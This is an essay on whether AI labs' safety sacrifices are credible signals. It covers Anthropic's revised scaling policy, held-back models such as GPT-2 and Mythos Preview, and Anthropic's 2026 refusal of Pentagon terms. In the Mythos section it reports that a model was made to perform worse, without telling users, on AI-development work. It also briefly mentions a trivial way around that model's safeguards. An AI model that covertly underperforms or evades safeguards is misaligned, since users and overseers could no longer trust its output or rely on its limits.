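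Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to favour it on balance. They argue that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its exception and pretended that the added risk was small, or dropped the promise openly. They think the last option was best. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that if only regulation can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

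### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic followed its own rules when it dropped the promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had always allowed revisions, the board approved this one, and Anthropic published it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Critics object to what Anthropic led people to believe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, argued that the company and its staff had presented the promises as firm to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the RSP had been meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. But he agreed that it had played some part in recruitment. He also said that many employees, himself included, had made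 the promises sound more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism".

Karnofsky likewise accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for responsible scaling policies. Others who promoted these policies put more weight on a pause. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay written when labs were first adopting them, praised policies like Anthropic's partly because they made a pause more likely if safeguards came too slowly.

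The timing also supports the critics. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas said that staff could see early discussion of it in January. The following month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The change was only a proposal until the board approved it, which Mowshowitz reports happened shortly before its release, but for about a year outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company knew might not last.

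Anthropic followed its procedures but still broke what many people had reasonably taken to be a promise. Habryka, one of its critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise.

### How staff and rivals reacted

The employees who commented publicly mostly supported the change, with regrets. Thomas thought version 3.0 was better but felt "something like mourning" for the spirit of the original. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave. Karnofsky reports that people inside Anthropic debated whether the roadmap would motivate them as strongly as the threat of a pause had. The people quoted here still worked at Anthropic and chose to write publicly, so their views may not be typical.

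Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk could not keep up with the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Painter liked the new reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Rivals did not quickly take Anthropic's place as the most cautious lab. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed a similar concern that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on promises to pause.

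Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. That may have happened, but Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened frameworks in 2025. Competition was pushing all of the companies toward weaker promises.

### When keeping a promise is evidence

The invented labs from the discussion of signaling help to explain how little the promise revealed while it lasted. Suppose that breaking a promise to pause would cost either lab the $300 million that outsiders' trust is worth, and that the careful lab values the reduction in risk at $250 million:

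| Cost of the pause | Careful lab | Indifferent lab |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise |
| $500m | Keeps its promise | Breaks it |
| $5bn | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Outsiders can tell a careful lab from an indifferent one only in the middle case. The ASL-3 safeguards were closer to the first case, since Anthropic says it introduced them at reasonable cost. The pause that Karnofsky foresaw was closer to the last, unless a careful lab would value a pause of several years far more highly than an indifferent one would. If he is right that a lab pausing alone would make the world less safe, a careful lab has no more reason to pause than an indifferent one, and outsiders could never have used the promise to tell them apart.

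Dropping the promise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't care about safety. It is much stronger evidence that they expected the penalty for breaking it to hurt Anthropic less than keeping it would. Rivals could see that too, and any lab considering a similar retreat now knows that the company best known for its promise to pause dropped it and carried on.

The timing is some evidence of Anthropic's candour, since an indifferent lab could have kept taking credit for the promise until the day it had to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, wrote that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due", but Anthropic dropped this one earlier and explained why. Candour was also in its interest, however, because the old rules were already distorting its work and a last-minute reversal would have looked worse.

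The new promises to publish reports deserve some trust, since they are easier to keep and outsiders can see whether a report appears. Promises to delay need a penalty that the lab can't remove by editing its own policy. California can fine a lab for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic keeps a separate document to meet its legal obligations, so it is unclear how much of the RSP, if any, the fines would cover.

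## Models held back from release: GPT-2, Claude and Mythos Preview

A lab can rewrite a promise to delay a release, but it cannot recover the sales it lost by holding a model back. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Anthropic kept its first Claude model from the public for about six months in 2022 and 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

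In each case the lab said it was being cautious. But a lab that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power to customers, investors and recruits, so a lab that did not believe in the danger might make the same claim.

### GPT-2: nine months, in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, though it often took a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI published a version 8% of the size and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company held the model back because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

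OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build an equivalent model but hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions while outside partners studied the largest. It released the full model in November.

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that most academics who worked on language had reacted negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering PR tactic, according to VentureBeat. The Next Web quotes another researcher,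 Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI's announcement also ended its discussion of the dangers by inviting people excited about such models to apply for jobs.

People who worked on AI policy were much more favourable. CSET recalled that they welcomed the attempt to start a discussion of publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

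Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI little money, because GPT-2 was a research model, not a product. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers, who could not check the results. But the decision also brought far more attention than an ordinary paper would have, so a lab that thought GPT-2 harmless could easily have made the same choice.

Later events did not settle whether the caution was necessary. By the summer, OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2 could write text as credible as New York Times articles, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, but OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. Perhaps staged release had prevented misuse, or perhaps few people had wanted to misuse the model.

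### What other developers copied

OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the full GPT-2 model, and some of them also chose to release theirs in stages. The clearest case of influence is Conor Leahy, an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He decided to keep it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. His reversal of an announced plan is good evidence of influence, but he seems to have changed his mind because of those conversations rather than anything OpenAI had given up.

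*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) traced how developers released the best-known models from 2018 to 2022. Restricted access became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models at large companies, but few of those companies released their models in stages. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher stayed completely closed, and OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service that it controlled. Stability AI began releasing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

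Keeping a model's weights private also makes business sense, because the company can charge for access and competitors find it harder to copy its work. Models were becoming more valuable at the time, so the labs would probably have become more secretive even without GPT-2. Staged release, which ends with everyone having the model, lacked this commercial appeal and spread much less.

### Claude: a delay that few people could see

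Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 without making any announcement about the model's danger. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He said the delay "had real commercial consequences, but set the culture of the company".

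He went further on a podcast in February 2026, calling the decision "very commercially expensive" and saying that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had gained a few months. The delay had been public knowledge since at least October 2023, when CSET wrote about it, though NDTV reported it as a revelation.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release Claude until March 2023. If the delay lasted six months, only two or three of those months came before ChatGPT. By Amodei's account, the race had begun by the time ChatGPT launched, so Anthropic cannot have been trying to avoid starting one in the months that followed. It may have spent those months on safety tests, or on the ordinary work of turning a model into a product.

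The cost is also easy to overstate. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", and hardly anyone expected it to become so popular. A lab that held back a chatbot in the summer of 2022 therefore seemed to be giving up only modest sales. How much we can learn about a lab from a costly act depends on the cost its managers expected when they decided. In this case, that was probably much smaller than the cost Amodei described in 2026.

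Rivals did not know that Anthropic was holding Claude back, so they could not follow its example. Some critics suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude's abilities and that this encouraged it to launch ChatGPT sooner. Their suspicion is only guesswork, but if it is right, the delay had the opposite of its intended effect on the rival that mattered most.

A lab gets no publicity from holding back a model it has told nobody about, so people who learned of the delay later have no reason to suspect that publicity motivated the original decision. They can question the motives for disclosing it, though, because companies can choose to reveal the past decisions that look best in hindsight, and outsiders can't know what was left out. Regulators and recruits can still learn something about a lab's managers from a sacrifice disclosed later, but they have to take the managers' word for the reasons.

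Only Anthropic's own staff could watch the company hold Claude back. If Amodei is right about the company's culture, the delay affected employees before anyone else, as the solar study would suggest, but the evidence for this is a chief executive's praise of his own company. Employees who joined later only heard about the delay as a story, which is easy to tell. In the same answer, Amodei cited the Responsible Scaling Policy and said that Anthropic's commitments had held up "pretty well" so far, but the company dropped its promise to pause about a year later.

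### The CSET comparison and the quarrel at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report that applied four kinds of costly signal to AI, used the Claude delay as an example. It argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by holding the model back and accepting the loss of future revenue. It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

CSET judged OpenAI less favorably than Anthropic. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how it had been tested. Researchers liked the document, but CSET judged that it had failed as a broader signal because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. CSET argued that Anthropic, by waiting to release Claude, had shown that it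 was willing to avoid this kind of "frantic corner-cutting".

The contrast is partly fair, since ChatGPT did set off a race and Anthropic did wait. But the model behind ChatGPT was already in wide use among OpenAI's customers, and neither company could have known how the public would react. CSET also treated Anthropic's delay as a signal without explaining who could have received it in 2022.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her by email and tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. He told her she had harmed the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work, but told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better.

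The quarrel then turned to honesty. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that Altman had played board members off against one another to get Toner out. Someone familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. Tasha McCauley, also a board member at the time, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she discussed how Altman had misled another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner.

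Toner was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. She resigned after most of the staff threatened to leave and Altman returned. In an interview six months later, she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). People familiar with the board's thinking told TIME that the argument over the paper had not caused the dismissal, but that it was one of several incidents that had led the directors to lose trust in him.

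The paper had attracted almost no public attention when Altman objected to it. A few pages in an academic report apparently worried the head of the best-known AI lab, which suggests that labs care how outsiders rank their commitment to safety. That does not mean they will hold models back to improve their ranking, since in this case it was easier to put pressure on the person who wrote the assessment.

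### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published a 244-page system card with it. *The Deferral Trap* calls publishing the card an unusual step for a model that Anthropic did not intend to release publicly. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

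Sceptics responded much as they had to GPT-2. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that nobody could evaluate. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

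This time, however, outsiders could test the claim. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones. On one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills separately, one of which is exploiting known flaws. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they had seen results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

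The advance was less clear in the other skill, finding flaws in the first place. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic was therefore right that the model was exceptional, though more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

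The revenue Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate. It kept selling its other models, and it promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it set the price of its own service. They also worked like a free trial, letting companies such as Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare try the model on their own systems. Restricting access may also have saved scarce computing power.

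The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a restriction that had little to do with hacking, under which Anthropic made Fable perform worse, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing advanced language models. This may have been a precaution against AI speeding up AI research, but it also hindered Anthropic's competitors.

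Within days the White House imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. Mowshowitz thought the problem was trivial, because the method amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and other models on the market could find the same flaws. If he is right, Amodei's resistance was consistent with the caution he had shown in April. Even so, a lab that has just publicized the danger of its models should not be surprised when a government acts on the warning.

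### Did rivals hold anything back?

There is little sign that they did. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and funded work to find software flaws through its own programme, Daybreak. CSIS notes that other leading companies made similar announcements about models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own. But announcing a dangerous ability is the part of Anthropic's conduct that also serves as advertising, and other companies can copy it without giving up any sales.

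GPT-5.5 is an imperfect test because it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, so OpenAI could reasonably have thought it did not need the same treatment. Anthropic was also still well ahead when it released Fable 5, so from June it set rivals the example of releasing such models with safeguards.

Amodei saw more influence on policy. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, used Mythos Preview as its main evidence that governments should test powerful models and block unsafe ones. He was encouraged that Anthropic's "peers" were starting to agree with positions it had long advocated. He did not say that the restricted release had influenced any of them, and the model's abilities would have been alarming whether or not Anthropic had sold it.

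### When a sacrifice is also an advertisement

Trust is worth $300 million to either of the two invented labs, and the reduced risk is worth $250 million to the careful one, so only the careful lab would accept a $500 million delay. But if calling the model dangerous also brings either lab $250 million worth of publicity, the indifferent lab gains $550 million in trust and publicity, so it holds its model back too. The delay would then have to cost between $550 million and $800 million for only the careful lab to accept it.

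Outsiders do not know what the publicity is worth, so they cannot tell whether a delay cost the company enough to be credible. The value also varies widely, since a young company that needs investors may gain more from a frightening announcement than one whose products many people already use.

Publicity creates another problem, even when the lab is sincere. By holding back a model, a lab shows that it believes the model is powerful and would be dangerous to release. A rival may accept that the model is powerful but ignore the danger, and so be encouraged to build the same thing faster.

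### Evidence that would separate the motives

Outsiders could better judge why a lab held a model back if they knew how long it waited, what business it lost, and how much of the account came from people outside the lab.

| | GPT-2 | First Claude | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time held back | Nine months, in stages | About six months | Nine weeks, until a model of the same class went on sale |
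| Known loss of business | Almost none | The consumer lead, in Amodei's estimate | No figure for lost sales; up to $100m in credits |
| Publicity at the time | A great deal | Almost none | A great deal |
| What outsiders confirmed | Others could build the model | Little about the reasons | The model's strength at exploiting flaws |

A long delay is better evidence than a short one because most of the publicity comes in the first few days, while the lost sales grow every week. A lab that only wanted attention would find a reason to release the model fairly soon. Length alone means little, though, since holding back GPT-2 for nine months cost OpenAI less than a lab today might lose by holding back a commercial product for nine weeks. A delay is also more credible if the lab states in advance what will end it, such as partners fixing the worst flaws, because outsiders can then see whether the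 lab waited for that or for a competitor's launch.

Lost contracts would be more persuasive than an executive's estimate of lost market share. The best evidence would be customers who had offered to pay for the model and been turned away, or sales forecasts from before the decision. Giving access to the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and not only to famous companies with large budgets, would also suggest that the lab was worried about attacks rather than mainly seeking publicity or future sales.

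Outside testers can confirm that a model is as strong as the lab claims, but not why the lab held it back. A lab that was only advertising would welcome the confirmation, because it makes the advertisement more convincing. Outsiders would learn more about the motive from former employees, disappointed customers or court documents, especially if these showed that the sales staff had pressed for a release and lost the argument. The delays to training in autumn 2026 raise the same question about motives, but before a lab has a finished model to show off.

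## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026 the US defence department gave Anthropic three days to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits revealed some of the private emails and meetings behind the decision, which outsiders rarely get to see when a lab claims to have made a sacrifice.

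### The two uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

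That autumn the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar term into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought weapons that choose and attack targets without a human might one day be essential, but that current models were too unreliable to run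 them.

Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. So Anthropic was risking its government business for a promise it could not have verified.

### Threats, bans and two lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it did not accept the terms by 27 February. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days after the meeting. He pointed out that one threat implied Claude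 was a danger to national security, while the other implied it was essential.

On 27 February Trump announced his ban. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and other agencies began removing Claude. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

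Even so, negotiations continued. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
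|---|---|---|
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most of its claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The Washington judges gave the department much more latitude, holding that it had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They also rejected the claim of retaliation.

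Neither court required the department to keep using Claude. According to MeriTalk, officials said in June that they had completed about two thirds of the move to other suppliers. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work would soon move too. By early October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

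The legal fight was still going on in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

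The break with the government as a whole was less complete. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Claude Mythos Preview, and news reports that Lin cites said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

### What the refusal cost

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, as the Washington judges noted in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The largest known contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was roughly $14 billion shortly before the dispute.

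The designation put far more of Anthropic's business at risk than the contract alone. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that if all the restrictions stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026.

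How much of this Anthropic lost is unclear. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions, but Anthropic was suing over those losses and had good reason to emphasise them. Amodei (2026), reassuring customers in March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. The California court also suspended the widest bans within a month. In April the Washington judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

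Anthropic also made gains after the refusal. Lightsource reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the ban. It also reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from about $14 billion to nearly $20 billion within weeks. The refusal probably explains little of that increase, since much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic complained of damage to its reputation before its planned stock-market listing, but the listing went ahead in November.

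### Would an indifferent lab have refused?

Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. If only the contract had been at stake, their criticism would have had some merit. The invented lab that cares nothing for safety but gains $300 million from being trusted and $250 million from publicity would give up a $200 million contract for those gains.

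The threats changed the calculation. Suppose the designation would cost the lab another $3 billion. Refusing leaves the lab $350 million ahead if the government is bluffing, so it is worthwhile only if the lab thinks the chance that the government will carry out the threat is below about 12%. Hegseth had made the threat in person and set a deadline, but the government had never publicly applied the designation to an American company, and Anthropic may have doubted that it would.

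The refusal is still better evidence than the delay of the first Claude model, because Anthropic refused knowing roughly what the government might do to it. The cost of the delay became clear only after ChatGPT took off.

The emails disclosed in court also support Anthropic's account. Between December and March, Amodei repeatedly told Michael in private that Claude was not safe for these two uses, gave detailed technical reasons, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He began making these arguments before the dispute reached the press. Of all the evidence in the AI cases so far, these emails come closest to the overheard conversation that was so persuasive in the solar experiments. But Amodei was writing to someone he was bargaining with, so he had reason to sound principled.

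### Support in words and in contracts

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI, most of them at Google, signed an open letter asking their companies' leaders to refuse the same two uses. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief in the Washington court, but they did so "in their personal capacities", so it did not commit either company to anything.

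Trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. After the September ruling, CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the judges in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Companies had reason to object to such a precedent whatever they thought about surveillance or weapons.

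Rivals still took the work. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that OpenAI made a new deal with the department after the dispute. OpenAI announced the deal within hours of the ban. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

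OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI amended the contract to state more explicitly that nobody would intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

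The amendment is the best sign that Anthropic's stand affected a rival. OpenAI changed a deal it had already announced, on one of the two points Anthropic had made famous. But it gave up no business by doing so, and a limit that follows existing law does not address Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. Outsiders also can't easily compare the labs' terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

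In one respect, this case is a clearer test of influence than the others, because Hegseth's order applied to every AI supplier. No other leading lab is known to have lost its Pentagon business by refusing the terms.

Even rivals that agreed with Anthropic had good reasons not to join its refusal. A refusal puts pressure on the department only if it can't buy something similar elsewhere, so each lab that accepted the terms weakened Anthropic's position and could win the work Anthropic had lost. The punishment must also have deterred other labs. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment. In Henrich's model, people tend to copy the successful, and a rival's board would not have seen Anthropic as successful in March 2026.

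### Project Maven: a pledge that lasted less than seven years

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2018 over a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter objecting to the company's involvement in war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

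The Maven contract was small for Google, reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Google gave up a bigger opportunity in October 2018, when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited its principles but also admitted that it lacked the certifications for part of the work, so it sacrificed less than it appeared to.

Google's example did not create a norm among its rivals. Amazon and Microsoft said publicly that they would keep working with the military, and Palantir became a leading contractor on Maven.

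Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and companies and governments should work together on national security. By the end of that year, the Pentagon had chosen Google's Gemini as the first model on its new AI platform, GenAI.mil. Claude had meanwhile become part of Palantir's Maven system, the successor to the work Google's staff had rejected. The department removed Claude from the system in 2026.

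The pledge Google's employees won stood for more than six years, while military AI was a fairly small market. Google deleted the pledge once that market had grown and competitors were already serving it, and nobody outside the company could prevent the deletion.

Anthropic could also drop its limits. Its objection to autonomous weapons is explicitly about today's models, so it could drop that limit without contradicting itself once it judged its models reliable enough. Its objection to domestic surveillance rests on principle and would be harder to abandon quietly, particularly after a court case about it.

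### Who should set the limits?

The government's basic argument is that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces operate. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could phone the company for permission when they needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander would understandably not want to depend on that.

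The two Washington judges who sided with the government also worried about the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Neomi Rao called such models "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Justice Department maintained that Anthropic received the designation because it refused the contract terms, not because of its views on AI safety.

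Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to sell something isn't setting military policy. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another supplier. Lin agreed that it was free to do so, but she objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from private customers who also worked for the military. The fear of a sudden shutdown also looks weak, because the government never rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a model once the department was running it. A model might still refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it, but the department tests each new model before using it.

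The government's argument would be stronger if other labs had followed Anthropic's example. When one lab refuses, the department still has plenty of alternatives, but if every leading lab insisted on the same two limits, the labs would in effect be deciding what the military could do with AI. People who want restraint to spread between companies therefore have to say when companies should have that much influence over an elected government. On surveillance, Amodei answers that the law has not caught up with the technology. Someone who shares his worry could still think that Congress should fix the law and that, until it does, officials who answer to voters should decide.

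### Using AI and building it

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier promise to pause AI development, took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. That same week, Anthropic accepted serious risks to keep two limits on how a customer could use its AI.

The two decisions are more compatible than they might seem. Amodei opened his statement of refusal by stressing the importance of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Someone who believes that has reason both to build powerful models quickly and to stop democratic governments from misusing them.

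The refusal is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large risk for a principle they have stated, which should make their other promises somewhat more credible. But Anthropic could refuse and still train new models at the same pace and sell Claude to almost everyone else, whereas a long pause in training would have put its position at the front of the field at risk. The refusal therefore gave rivals rather little evidence about whether Anthropic would ever stop training a dangerous model.

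## Staff who resign, give up money or sign

When a company turns down a contract, outsiders have to guess how much of the decision came from principle and how much from legal advice or the hope of good publicity. An employee's resignation over safety is easier to interpret, because the person who makes the decision also gives up the job. Employees have also seen how the lab behaves in private, so a resignation can be evidence about the lab as well as about the person leaving.

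### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle very powerful AI responsibly. OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, saw the agreement and said it barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned.

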